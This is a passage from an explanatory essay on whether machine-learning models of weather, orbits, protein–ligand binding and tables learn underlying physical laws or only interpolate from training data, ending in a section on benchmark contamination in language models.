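Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the wind speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a number that depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, and the right side is the outward effect of moving in a circle on a rotating planet. At 20 degrees latitude, a wind of 50 metres per second 50 kilometres from the centre requires the pressure surface to rise by about 5.4 metres for each kilometre outward.

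The storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance. The forecasts did not satisfy it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and the copies trained on the full data were no closer to it, within the uncertainty, than the copies trained without strong cyclones. FourCastNet could therefore forecast a Category 5 storm fairly well while breaking one of the main physical relations in such storms, but only if its training data included similar storms.

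The failure is less informative about what a better learner could infer from weaker storms. Category 5 storms are much stronger than Category 2 storms, and several rules may fit the weaker storms equally well, just as Newton's and Einstein's formulas both fit slow objects. The experiment also covers only one model, from 2022. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to fail too because those models learn in a similar way, but they did not retrain any.

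### Dubai's rain in 2024

Meteorologists use "gray swan" for an extreme event that is physically possible but so rare that the historical record does not contain one. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) divides these events into two kinds. A regional gray swan is unprecedented where it happens, but the training data contain similar events of equal or greater strength elsewhere. A global gray swan is stronger than any similar event anywhere in the training data.

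The researchers' example of a regional gray swan is the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. In ERA5, an average of 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours over a box 100 kilometres on each side around the city. The 12-hour maximum for that box in the training data was 33 millimetres. The researchers estimate that rain this heavy falls there about once every 150 years, with an uncertainty range of 38 to 140,000 years. The southerly wind and the humidity each had precedents, but their combination was new and carried more moisture northward than any earlier storm there.

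Two of three learned models forecast the storm well five days ahead. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, and AIFS, from the European Centre, both predicted a peak above 50 millimetres. FuXi predicted the timing and winds correctly but a peak of only about 25 millimetres. Eight days ahead, GraphCast predicted more than 40 millimetres. The European Centre's physics-based model also forecast the event quite accurately, so the starting conditions contained enough information for a model that solves the physical equations.

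A forecast of 50 millimetres of rain where the previous maximum was 33 could reflect either extrapolation or translocation. In translocation, a model succeeds on a case that is new in one place because similar cases occurred elsewhere in its training data. The researchers tracked winter storms of the same type between 20 and 50 degrees north and found many that the model could have learned from, with as much rain as Dubai's or more, up to 126 millimetres in 12 hours.

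They looked for translocation in two ways. The first was to calculate the effective receptive field, which maps how much a slight change in each input at each point on the globe would change the predicted rain in Dubai. For a forecast six hours ahead, GraphCast depended mostly on nearby weather but also on points all over the world, and AIFS depended on a wide band of latitudes, so both used inputs from farther away than weather could travel in six hours.

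This is weak evidence, since the map covers only the weather on the day of the forecast. Translocation concerns what a model learned from storms years earlier. A network that uses the same weights everywhere could apply what it learned in one place to another, even if each forecast used only local inputs. Sun and colleagues caution that a wide receptive field does not prove learning from distant places.

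In the second test, the researchers trained GraphCast further on data from 2008 to 2017 in which they had capped the rain in similar storms outside Dubai at 30 millimetres per 12 hours. They left Dubai's data unchanged. GraphCast's rainfall forecast for the 2024 storm fell to slightly above 30 millimetres. The cap should have made no difference if the model had worked from weaker storms in Dubai. It still predicted the right winds and pressures, and its accuracy over 72 other dates in 2024 hardly changed.

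That result shows convincingly that GraphCast's rainfall forecasts for Dubai depend on what it learned elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate. The retraining data kept the heavy storms and gave them false rainfall totals, whereas the cyclone experiment left storms out. Even a network that had learned a sound rule for predicting rain from moisture would have had to abandon that rule to fit such data. A cleaner test would delete the storms and train from scratch, but the researchers judged this too expensive for GraphCast.

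They looked separately for signs of extrapolation and found none. The five heaviest rainfalls from storms of this type between 2020 and 2023 each exceeded 90 millimetres in 12 hours, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 millimetres. GraphCast's global training data included 126 millimetres, so it underpredicted these rainfalls even though they required no extrapolation beyond that global range.

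Part of the shortfall comes from smoothing. Neural networks tend to learn broad patterns before fine ones. Training also penalises a forecast twice for putting a sharp burst of rain slightly in the wrong place, once for missing rain where it fell and once for predicting rain where it didn't, which favours blurred forecasts. FuXi's forecast for Dubai reached 44 millimetres one day ahead but only 25 five days ahead, although the event was equally rare in both cases. Sun and colleagues accept that smoothing could also have hidden some real extrapolation.

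They also suggest that a successful forecast like the one for Dubai might be ordinary interpolation inside the network. If the network represents storms in a way that hardly depends on place, a Dubai storm could lie among stronger storms from other regions. Translocation still satisfies part of the definition of first-principles reasoning, because the forecast remains correct when a storm is moved to another desert or ocean, which changes few of the effects that matter. It does not test whether the forecast would also follow physical law in conditions that occurred nowhere in training.

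### Record heat and the conditional mean

Case studies of single storms don't show how learned models perform on unprecedented weather in general. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a point on land broke the 1979–2017 record there for that calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone, though one heatwave can set many records at neighbouring points.

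Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the European Centre's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. The learned models were mostly more accurate over all weather, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at almost every forecast range, with its largest lead in forecasts a few days ahead or less. The learned models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for record heat and too warm for record cold. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if a soft cap held each forecast near the old local extreme. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models systematically struggle to extrapolate.

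Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that this comparison is between two different kinds of forecast. The three learned models are deterministic, meaning they give a single answer, and they are trained to minimise squared error. The best answer by that measure is the conditional mean, the average of all the outcomes possible given the available information.

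Suppose a certain weather situation has an 80% chance of producing an afternoon high of 36 °C and a 20% chance of producing 42 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The conditional mean is 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 42 = 37.2 °C. Forecasting 37.2 every time gives an average squared error of 5.76, against 7.2 for always forecasting 36 and 28.8 for always forecasting 42. A deterministic model perfectly trained to minimize squared error would therefore forecast 37.2 every time and never forecast a record, even though 20% of these days break it. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather and would forecast either 36 or 42.

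The objection explains well why there were so few forecast records. It also weakens the evidence for a soft cap, because even a perfect average misses by more when the outcome is more extreme. But it does not fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records. On the days that reach 42 °C, the average forecast is wrong by 4.8 degrees. A single run drawn at random from the same two outcomes would be exactly right one time in five and wrong by 6 degrees otherwise. Its root-mean-square error would be 5.4 degrees, which is still larger than the average forecast's error.

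To beat the average on those days, HRES must have either used better information, perhaps from its finer grid, or had a warm bias. It slightly overpredicted the number of heat records at short range, which suggests a warm bias. Zhang and colleagues also found the largest gap at short range, where averaging should do the least harm because few outcomes remain possible.

They had also anticipated that selecting cases by their outcome favors a model that predicts extremes too often, because its false alarms are not counted. They therefore repeated the comparison on cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES was again more accurate.

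Wessel and colleagues avoid the mismatch by comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. In the example above, a good ensemble of 50 would have about 40 forecasts at 36 °C and ten at 42 °C. The researchers tested two of Google's learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of the earlier GenCast, against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022.

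Between 39 and 45% of that year's heat records, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble predicted, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for GenCast. In London on 19 July 2022, during a European heatwave, the temperature exceeded the forecasts of every member of the physics ensemble both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles gave it a substantial probability.

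These miss rates make the physics ensemble look worse than it is. The researchers also applied a standard statistical correction to it, adjusting its average and spread at each place based on its errors in 2018 and 2019. The corrected ensemble missed 9 to 16% of the records, about as few as WeatherNext 2. Most of the difference in misses therefore came from the original ensemble being too narrow and too cool, which a simple formula can correct. The learned models still scored better on the quality of their forecast probabilities. For records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the uncorrected physics ensemble's score by 24% and GenCast by 21%, compared with 14% for the corrected ensemble.

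The comparison also depends on the reference data. The main results use the European Centre's operational estimate of the weather, on which developers had also fine-tuned the two learned models. That estimate contains 795,818 record cases for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Measured against ERA5, the learned models' advantage was inconsistent, and the physics ensemble had the better probability score for records in forecasts valid at midnight Greenwich time. Measured against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models again did better, but by a smaller margin. Between 50 and 52% of station records exceeded every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics ensemble.

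Wessel and colleagues make a good case that current learned ensembles are at least as useful as the physics-based ensemble for heat. Their study covers one variable in one year, and they leave open whether this also holds for extreme rain and cyclones.

### Whether a broken record is new to the model

A model can improve forecasts of records without extrapolating. Both studies count local records, and Wessel and colleagues use a separate record for each hour of the day. The heat that broke London's record in July 2022 would have been ordinary on a summer afternoon in much of Arabia, so a model could have learned from other regions how dry soil, strong sun and hot wind combine to produce such temperatures. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, but that any such limits do not yet make the forecasts of record heat worse than those of the physics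 ensemble.

Many of the heat records that Zhang and colleagues studied were also well within the global range of temperatures, so what they call an extrapolation problem may partly be a failure to translocate. GraphCast was one of the models that underestimated those records, but it was also one of the two that forecast Dubai's rain well. Apparently, it can apply what it learned in one region to some extremes elsewhere but not others, or else the averaging hides the transfer.

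Testing extrapolation in the stricter sense requires a global gray swan. These events are rare by definition, so researchers have tried several substitutes.

One way to test a learned weather model on unprecedented heat is to generate a very large number of forecasts and see how extreme they become. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) describes 7,424 alternative versions of that summer generated by a learned model. The hottest exceeded both the observations and a smaller physics-based ensemble. On 30% of the land area, they also exceeded a statistical extrapolation from the tail of the smaller ensemble. A learned model can evidently produce temperatures with no precedent in the observations, but these heatwaves did not happen, so there are no measurements to show whether the extra heat is physically sound or an error.

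Another approach is to measure how error changes as test conditions move away from the training data. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) did this for climate emulators, which are networks that replace parts of a climate simulation. Across 336 trained models and 1,008 tests in unfamiliar seasons and regions, errors grew with statistical distance from the training conditions, whatever the network design. The paper concludes that no current emulator has learned the underlying dynamics well enough to generalise beyond its training conditions.

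The best candidate for a counterexample is StormGen, which Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) describe in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. StormGen takes the first hours of a rainstorm over southeast Texas and generates many possible continuations. Before training, the researchers withheld the 96 storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey (2017). They then gave StormGen the beginning of each withheld storm and a general instruction to produce an extreme one, and it generated 32 continuations for each. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak rainfall, and this share did not fall steadily as the storms became more severe.

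Tsao and colleagues see this as support for "some extrapolation". FourCastNet showed nothing similar when trained without strong cyclones. But StormGen generally makes storms longer and wetter than real ones, and a generator with that bias will produce storms in the withheld region whether or not it has learned how severe storms work. In the Harvey test, given one hour of rain, it produced a median of 268 millimetres over two Houston watersheds in the next 24 hours, compared with a reference value of 168. It was also told to produce an extreme storm, which is information a forecaster would not have. The evidence would be stronger if StormGen could predict from a storm's beginning whether it would become extreme.

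### Cyclone forecasts in 2026

Operational forecasting of tropical cyclones has improved quickly. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested learned ensembles on 178 cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and from 2025. For 2025, they could score 41 storms on how much probability each ensemble gave to the storm's actual positions. FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, beat the European Centre's physics ensemble on about 90% of them, and GenCast beat it on 78%. In the earlier years, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the physics ensemble on 68% of 106 storms.

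FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds for much of the forecast, even though developers had fine-tuned them on data with stronger winds. Their storms resembled those in ERA5, where cyclones are too weak. The models did reproduce the tendency of wind to rise as pressure falls. The rank correlation between pressure and wind, which is −1 if the storm with the lower pressure always has the stronger wind, was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the reference data.

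That agreement is a less strict test than the gradient-wind balance that FourCastNet failed. A rank correlation only requires stronger winds to go with lower pressures, while the balance sets how strong the wind must be at each distance from the storm's centre. So Chalumeau and colleagues say the agreement does not show that the models have learned an explicit physical mechanism.

Google DeepMind has since largely overcome the weakness in predicting wind strength by adding data. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained a model called WeatherNext Cyclones jointly on global weather data and a database of the positions, sizes and wind speeds of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The database is about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes of weather data. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day position forecasts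 were off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the European Centre's ensemble. Its three-day wind speed forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised American hurricane model with a much finer grid, a gain that Alet and colleagues equate with a decade of progress in physics-based models.

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's model in 2025. Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, as of September 2026, its storm track forecasts had been more accurate that year than those of every other publicly available model and the Center's own official forecasts. In early October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would head towards the western Florida Panhandle,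 where it came ashore, as Meszaros (2026) recounts in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

Alet and colleagues write that their results challenge the view that machine learning does poorly on extreme events, and the results do challenge it if the claim is about usefulness. But WeatherNext improved on strong winds because it trained on thousands of real cyclones, including the strongest on record. This fits the finding that FourCastNet could forecast Category 5 storms only when its training data included comparable ones. Nobody in these studies retrained WeatherNext without the strong cyclones.

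Physics-based models are also still useful. When Alet and colleagues combined their model, WeatherNext, with the set of wind-speed forecasts that the Hurricane Center already averages, the combination was about 6% more accurate than the set alone. At longer range, the set alone predicted wind speed better than WeatherNext did.

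## Correct predictions from a model that has not learned the law

FourCastNet forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, but its forecasts broke the balance between wind and pressure. Many interacting laws govern the atmosphere, so a network could get one relation wrong and still have learned much of the physics. Planetary orbits are a simpler test case because one short law accounts for them, a computer can simulate millions of them, and researchers can compare a network's answers with the law directly.

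### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the early 1600s the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked out from observations that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. He also found how a planet speeds up near the Sun and how the length of its year grows with the size of its orbit. These rules predict positions very accurately, but they describe a pattern without giving a reason for it. Isaac Newton later supplied the reason. According to his law of gravitation, two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force

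F = G m₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant. Kepler's rules follow from this law and Newton's laws of motion, and so do answers to many questions that Kepler's rules don't cover.

As long as the Sun's mass stays the same, extending Earth's known ellipse and applying Newton's law give the same positions for a single planet, so even a long run of correct predictions doesn't show which method produced them. The predictions would differ if the Sun's mass suddenly doubled. Someone who knew only the ellipse would still predict the same orbit and a 365-day year. Under Newton's law, Earth would fall to a third of its present distance from the Sun, swing back out, and complete each orbit in about 141 days.

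### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval like a word, so the network learned to predict a planet's next position much as a language model predicts the next word.

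The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position on solar systems outside its training data. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

The researchers devised an inductive-bias probe to find out which rule the network had learned. A learner's inductive bias, its preference for some rules over others, matters most when there are few data, so the probe fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on many small new tasks and examines how it fills in the rest of the data.

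The probe starts from a proposed "world model", which consists of a set of states and a function φ that assigns a state to every input. For orbits, the input x is the sequence of positions so far. The state φ(x) consists of the two masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to its star, because under Newton's laws these determine what happens next. The researchers make up tasks whose answers depend only on the state, fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each one, and compare its answers for pairs of new inputs. When there are finitely many states and the answers are yes or no, they calculate two numbers:

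R-IB = the probability that two inputs get the same answer, if their states are the same

D-IB = 1 − the probability that two inputs get the same answer, if their states differ

R-IB and D-IB are both averages over tasks and pairs of inputs, which Vafa and colleagues rescale so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model that answers "yes" to everything would score perfectly on R-IB but fail on D-IB, so both metrics are needed.

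Orbital states vary continuously, so for orbits the researchers measured how closely the answers for two inputs agreed across 100 tasks of 100 examples each. They compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model given the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Five laws of gravity

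The researchers also tested whether the network could predict force. They fine-tuned it on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and had it predict the rest. They had scaled the forces so that the strongest pull on each planet was 1, which removes the masses from the problem and leaves only the direction of the Sun and the inverse-square rule. The network's predictions were still poor.

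Next they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula, to fit the network's predictions. Five random samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). None of the five contained both masses and the distance.

The network probably doesn't use these formulas. A search program returns its best formula even when the predictions follow no simple pattern, and cos(cos(x)) varies only between 0.54 and 1. The exercise does show that the predictions don't follow the inverse-square law and that no other single law fits them all.

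A planet's own mass cancels out of its motion around a much heavier star, so nobody could work out the full force from the orbit alone. The task could therefore seem unfair, but the researchers included two force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary along each orbit. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and symbolic regression then gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is no better.

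Symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples, even though the oracle didn't use the law. It only interpolated from the forces in the two training examples with the most similar states. The test therefore measures whether a network sorts orbits by the quantities that matter in Newtonian mechanics. A network could pass without deriving anything, but one that fails isn't even using those quantities.

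### Enough of the board to choose a move

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to two other domains, using five kinds of network in each. In the first, a marker moves left or right along a line of up to five positions. The second is the board game Othello, in which the state is the arrangement of pieces. After training on sequences of moves, the networks gave a legal move as their top prediction every time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello.

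Their probe scores were much lower. With five positions on the line, R-IB ranged from 0.48 for the transformer to 0.78 for an older design called an LSTM. In Othello, R-IB was between 0.56 and 0.70, and D-IB between 0.61 and 0.80.

The networks seemed to group boards partly by which moves were legal next. Two different Othello boards can allow the same moves, and the transformer distinguished such pairs less well (0.46) than pairs with different legal moves (0.63). Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one. This makes sense, since the original training scored only next-move predictions.

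The networks had still learned a lot about the board. When the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to judge which colour had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same design without the earlier Othello training. So a low probe score means that a network doesn't readily use the state when it has only 100 examples of a new task, though it may still contain information about the state.

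### The reply: continuous positions and a short memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit result to particular design choices, starting with the division of coordinates into 7,000 intervals. The network represents each interval by a list of numbers that starts out random, so it has to learn from data that interval 3,500 lies next to 3,501. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a weighted sum of these numbers accounted for only 86% of the variation in the true coordinate, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Gravitational force depends on distance, which a network cannot calculate accurately without accurate positions.

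More data improves the map, but slowly. In small experiments on waves, Liu and colleagues found that the unexplained share of the variation was roughly proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of intervals and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of intervals therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

They made three changes. They first replaced the intervals with ordinary continuous coordinates. This made long forecasts unstable, because small errors built up until the planet fell into its sun or flew away. They therefore also added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with its own errors. With the best noise level, the new version predicted orbits more accurately than the version with intervals at every training set size, but it still had not learned Newton's law.

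The third change was to cut the network's memory from 100 positions to two. The reason comes from Newton's laws of motion. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's position r approximately satisfies

r(next) = 2r(now) − r(previous) + a(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms on the right continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse, so a network that sees only two has to work out the bend.

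Liu and colleagues then used linear probes, which check whether a weighted sum of a network's internal values reproduces some quantity. When the network had a memory of two positions, the probes accounted for about 99.9% of the variation in the force, compared with about 90% when the memory was 100 positions. For the size and orientation of the ellipse, they accounted for about 99.8% with the long memory and 90% with the short one. The long-memory network had apparently learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did, and it also predicted orbits more accurately than the short-memory network.

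This reply supports Vafa and colleagues' main conclusion, because anyone choosing between Liu's networks by accuracy would have picked the Keplerian one. But it refutes the broader reading that transformers cannot learn Newtonian forces from orbits.

The Newtonian network had an easier problem, however. All of Liu and colleagues' planets orbit a sun of the same mass, whereas the stars in the original experiment ranged from half to five times the mass of the Sun. When the sun's mass is fixed, the acceleration depends only on the planet's position. If the mass can vary, the same two positions are compatible with a weak pull or a strong one, and a memory of two positions is too short to distinguish the two pulls. The researchers also chose that length because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. They tested whether the force can be read from inside the network, but not whether the network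 relies on it in new tasks, which the inductive-bias probe measures. They suggest that a Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations, but call this speculation.

### Drugs that stay in a ruined pocket

Models that predict the structure of molecules show a similar gap, and drug developers already use them. Many drugs are small molecules, called ligands, that fit into a pocket on a protein. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3, which are trained on structures measured in experiments, predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. On one common test, AlphaFold 3 places 81% of ligands correctly without the pocket's location as an input. The physics of binding is more complicated than gravity, but some of it is simple: opposite charges attract, like charges repel, and two atoms cannot occupy the same space.

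Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four co-folding models by destroying the pocket where ATP, a negatively charged molecule that carries energy in cells, binds to the human protein CDK2. They made three versions of the protein, replacing the 11 amino acids that touch ATP with glycine, which has almost no side chain to bind it; bulky phenylalanine, which fills the pocket; or amino acids of opposite size and polarity. All four models still put ATP in its usual place in the glycine version. In the other two versions, some models shifted it, but the predictions stayed strongly biased towards the original pocket, and several had overlapping atoms.

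To check what should happen, the researchers ran physics-based simulations of how often the ligand stays bound:

| Pocket of CDK2 | Share of time ATP is bound in simulation |
|---|---|
| Original | 61% |
| Glycine | 42% |
| Phenylalanine | 0% |
| Opposite properties | 0% |

So the glycine version is a weak test, since ATP still binds there fairly often, but the other two show clear failures. The same check also changes the assessment of one model, Chai-1, on a different task, in which the researchers attached methyl groups to a sugar one at a time to weaken its binding. Chai-1 predicted that the sugar would unbind after the first methyl group, which Masters and colleagues describe as the expected response. In their simulation, though, the sugar with one methyl group was still bound 81% of the time, and it unbound only after the second was added.

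The bias towards the old pocket is widespread. On a standard set of 285 complexes, more than half of AlphaFold 3's correct placements stayed the same after each kind of damage. The inputs may be part of the cause, because the models rely on related proteins retrieved from databases. A protein with a few changed amino acids still has the same relatives, so most of the input is unchanged.

In a larger study, *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy depends on similarity to the training data. They collected 2,600 complexes released after the models' training cutoff and scored each by how closely its pocket and the ligand's position in it resembled the nearest training example. All four models they compared became less accurate as the resemblance fell.

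To test whether unfamiliar complexes are harder, the researchers also ran a conventional docking program, which places ligands using approximate physical forces. Given the protein's correct shape, it did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes. This baseline is idealised, because nobody has that shape before solving the structure, but it shows that the physics of the unfamiliar cases is no harder. Another baseline copied the ligand's position from the most similar training complex and adjusted it slightly. On familiar complexes, it came quite close to AlphaFold 3's performance.

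More data of the same kind did not help much. Boltz-2, which trained on over 25,000 additional structures, had more test cases that resembled its training data but was no better on those that didn't. Adding physical constraints during prediction removed most of the overlapping atoms but did not change the dependence on familiar examples, so a prediction can look physically sound and still be in the wrong place.

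Newer systems have narrowed the gap. *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* (2026) reports that IsoDDE had a 50% success rate on the least familiar complexes, compared with 23.3% for AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company spun out of Google DeepMind, has disclosed little about how it built the system, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gain comes from better physics or from broader data. Testing IsoDDE on proteins whose binding pockets have been destroyed would be a good way to find out.

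Results on real mutations are more favourable than those on destroyed pockets. *BoltzOmics* compared predicted and measured drug binding for several human proteins. Boltz-2's correlation with experiment was about 0.75 on the normal proteins and between 0.48 and 0.60 on mutated ones. Physics-inspired docking programs reached 0.45 to 0.50 on the normal proteins and no more than about 0.40 on the mutants. Boltz-2 lost more of its accuracy than the docking programs did, but it was still more accurate than they were.

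Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, examined the full range of shapes that Boltz-2 can generate for a molecule, including rare ones. The model changed the molecule's shape in physically reasonable ways but favoured shapes close to the crystal structures in its training data. Hasyim concludes that the model has learned some physics and also memorised training data. This fits the destroyed-pocket results, where some models partly pushed a ligand out once its charge had become strongly positive.

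### 316 equations in tables

In the orbit and protein examples, a better-designed network might have learned the law. Tabular foundation models are a useful comparison because their training contained no physical laws to learn. These networks learn to fill in missing entries by training on a huge number of tables, and can then do so in a new table without further training.

*Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on tables generated from 316 equations: 120 standard physics formulas, 111 formulas of the same kind rewritten in unusual forms, and 85 containing invented terms. Each model received 50, 200 or 2,000 rows and had to predict 2,000 others. The researchers also checked the lists of real tables used to train two of the models and found none whose numerical target came from a formula. A further comparison found no advantage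 on tables the models had already seen, though it would have missed a small advantage.

The most accurate model, TabPFN-3, beat six conventional methods at predicting physics data in almost every case, even after the researchers had tuned those methods for each equation. It had trained only on artificial tables generated from random networks of causes and effects, with no physics data.

Its limits appeared outside the range of the data. The extrapolation test widened each variable's range, for example from 1 to 3 in the given rows to 0 to 4 in the test. The methods' results were more alike there, which Tenachi and colleagues attribute to a common failure. In a separate demonstration, they gave the models 200 exact measurements of a swinging system that gradually comes to rest. All four followed the swings within the measured period but stopped matching them within about half a swing after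 it, though they did settle near the correct resting point.

*TabularMath* (2026) found a similar drop with calculations taken from mathematics problems. The strongest tabular model, an earlier version of TabPFN, gave the exact answer 39.5% of the time on randomly chosen rows but only 7.8% of the time on rows outside the training range. Adding training rows improved accuracy on the randomly chosen rows but not on those outside the range.

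A physical law without random noise gives exact answers, so a model's uncertainty should shrink as its predictions improve. But when the data were exact, the two TabPFN models gave ranges that should have contained 80% of the true values and instead contained nearly all of them, as if some noise always remained. The models also showed no sign of using physical units, which can often reduce a problem to fewer variables. This is weaker evidence, because the models receive only numbers, with nothing to indicate which column is a mass and which is a speed.

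### Why the result does not transfer to language models

The orbit network and TabPFN-3 show that a model can make accurate predictions without having learned the underlying law. They provide little evidence about whether another accurate model has learned it. The orbit network had 109 million parameters and was originally trained only on positions. A large language model's training data includes Newton's law, its derivation and thousands of problems that use it, so the model has far more information to draw on.

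Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they listed 450 positions of a planet, gave the force at ten of them and asked for the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The problem was solvable, because the force times the squared distance is constant along an orbit, so one known value is enough to calculate the rest. But the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and did not mention force, so a model first had to infer what they were.

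All three models can state Newton's law when asked. Their failure looks more like not using the law than not knowing it. A novice in Chi and colleagues' study similarly mentioned energy conservation but never as a way to solve a problem. The experiment was also small, newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested, and the researchers could not fine-tune those models or afford to run the full probe on them. To find out whether the models lacked the law or just didn't use it, the researchers would at least have had to repeat the task with the numbers labelled as forces.

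## Contamination: what the model may have seen before the test

Besides physics textbooks and worked problems, a commercial language model's training data may well contain some of the questions that evaluators later use to test it. Contamination covers these questions, their answers and close equivalents, whether they were in the training data or the model can look them up during the test. Outsiders cannot remove this material from the training data and retrain the model, as researchers did with the strong cyclones, so they have to estimate how much of it the training data contained.

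### From the exact question to the formula

How much an earlier encounter matters depends on how much work it leaves to do. The one-metre pendulum released from 90 degrees, with its period of 2.37 seconds, can illustrate each grade of contamination:

| What the model had access to | Example | What a right answer can still show |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question and answer | The same question, followed by "2.37 seconds" | Nothing about reasoning |
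| A paraphrase with its answer | A lantern on a 100-centimetre cord | That the model recognises a reworded question |
| A solved analogue | A two-metre pendulum released from 80 degrees, fully worked | That it can adapt a method |
| The needed formula or law | The series for the period, or energy conservation | That it can choose the formula and apply it |
| A page found during the test | A forum post with the question and answer | That it can search |

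A right answer to a contaminated question is no evidence either way about whether the model reasoned. A model that had seen the exact question or a paraphrase before the test, or that found the answer on a page during it, could answer without any physics. It may still have reasoned, though. The small network that Du and colleagues trained kept computing true sums even for items whose false answers it had memorised.

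The formula is ordinary scientific knowledge that expert physicists also rely on, so a test of deduction can give it to the model openly. A test of discovery is invalid if the model already knows the formula, because a correct answer would not show that the model discovered it.

Solved analogues are the hardest grade of contamination to judge. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for them in the training data of Olmo 3, one of the few language models whose developers publish that data. They counted a training item as a "semantic duplicate" of a test item if learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item, a definition that covers both paraphrases and close analogues. They searched 1% of the general text and all of the later training data. They found duplicates for 76% of the problems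 in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds. One exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Any programmer should know how to write one, and any large collection of code will contain many. Duplicates of competition problems matter more, because those problems are supposed to require contestants to find an idea themselves.

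Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how duplicates affect scores. They trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the puzzles in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. Accuracy on that half rose from 66% to between 86 and 88%, and it rose just as much on the other half, which had no duplicates in this training. Training on texts that an automatic measure rated as similar, but that weren't duplicates, made almost no difference. Training on the duplicates didn't improve scores on a separate set of detective stories, though Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those from the start. The model seems to have gained a real skill that extends to new puzzles of the same kind, but perhaps not much further.

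### Answers found during the test

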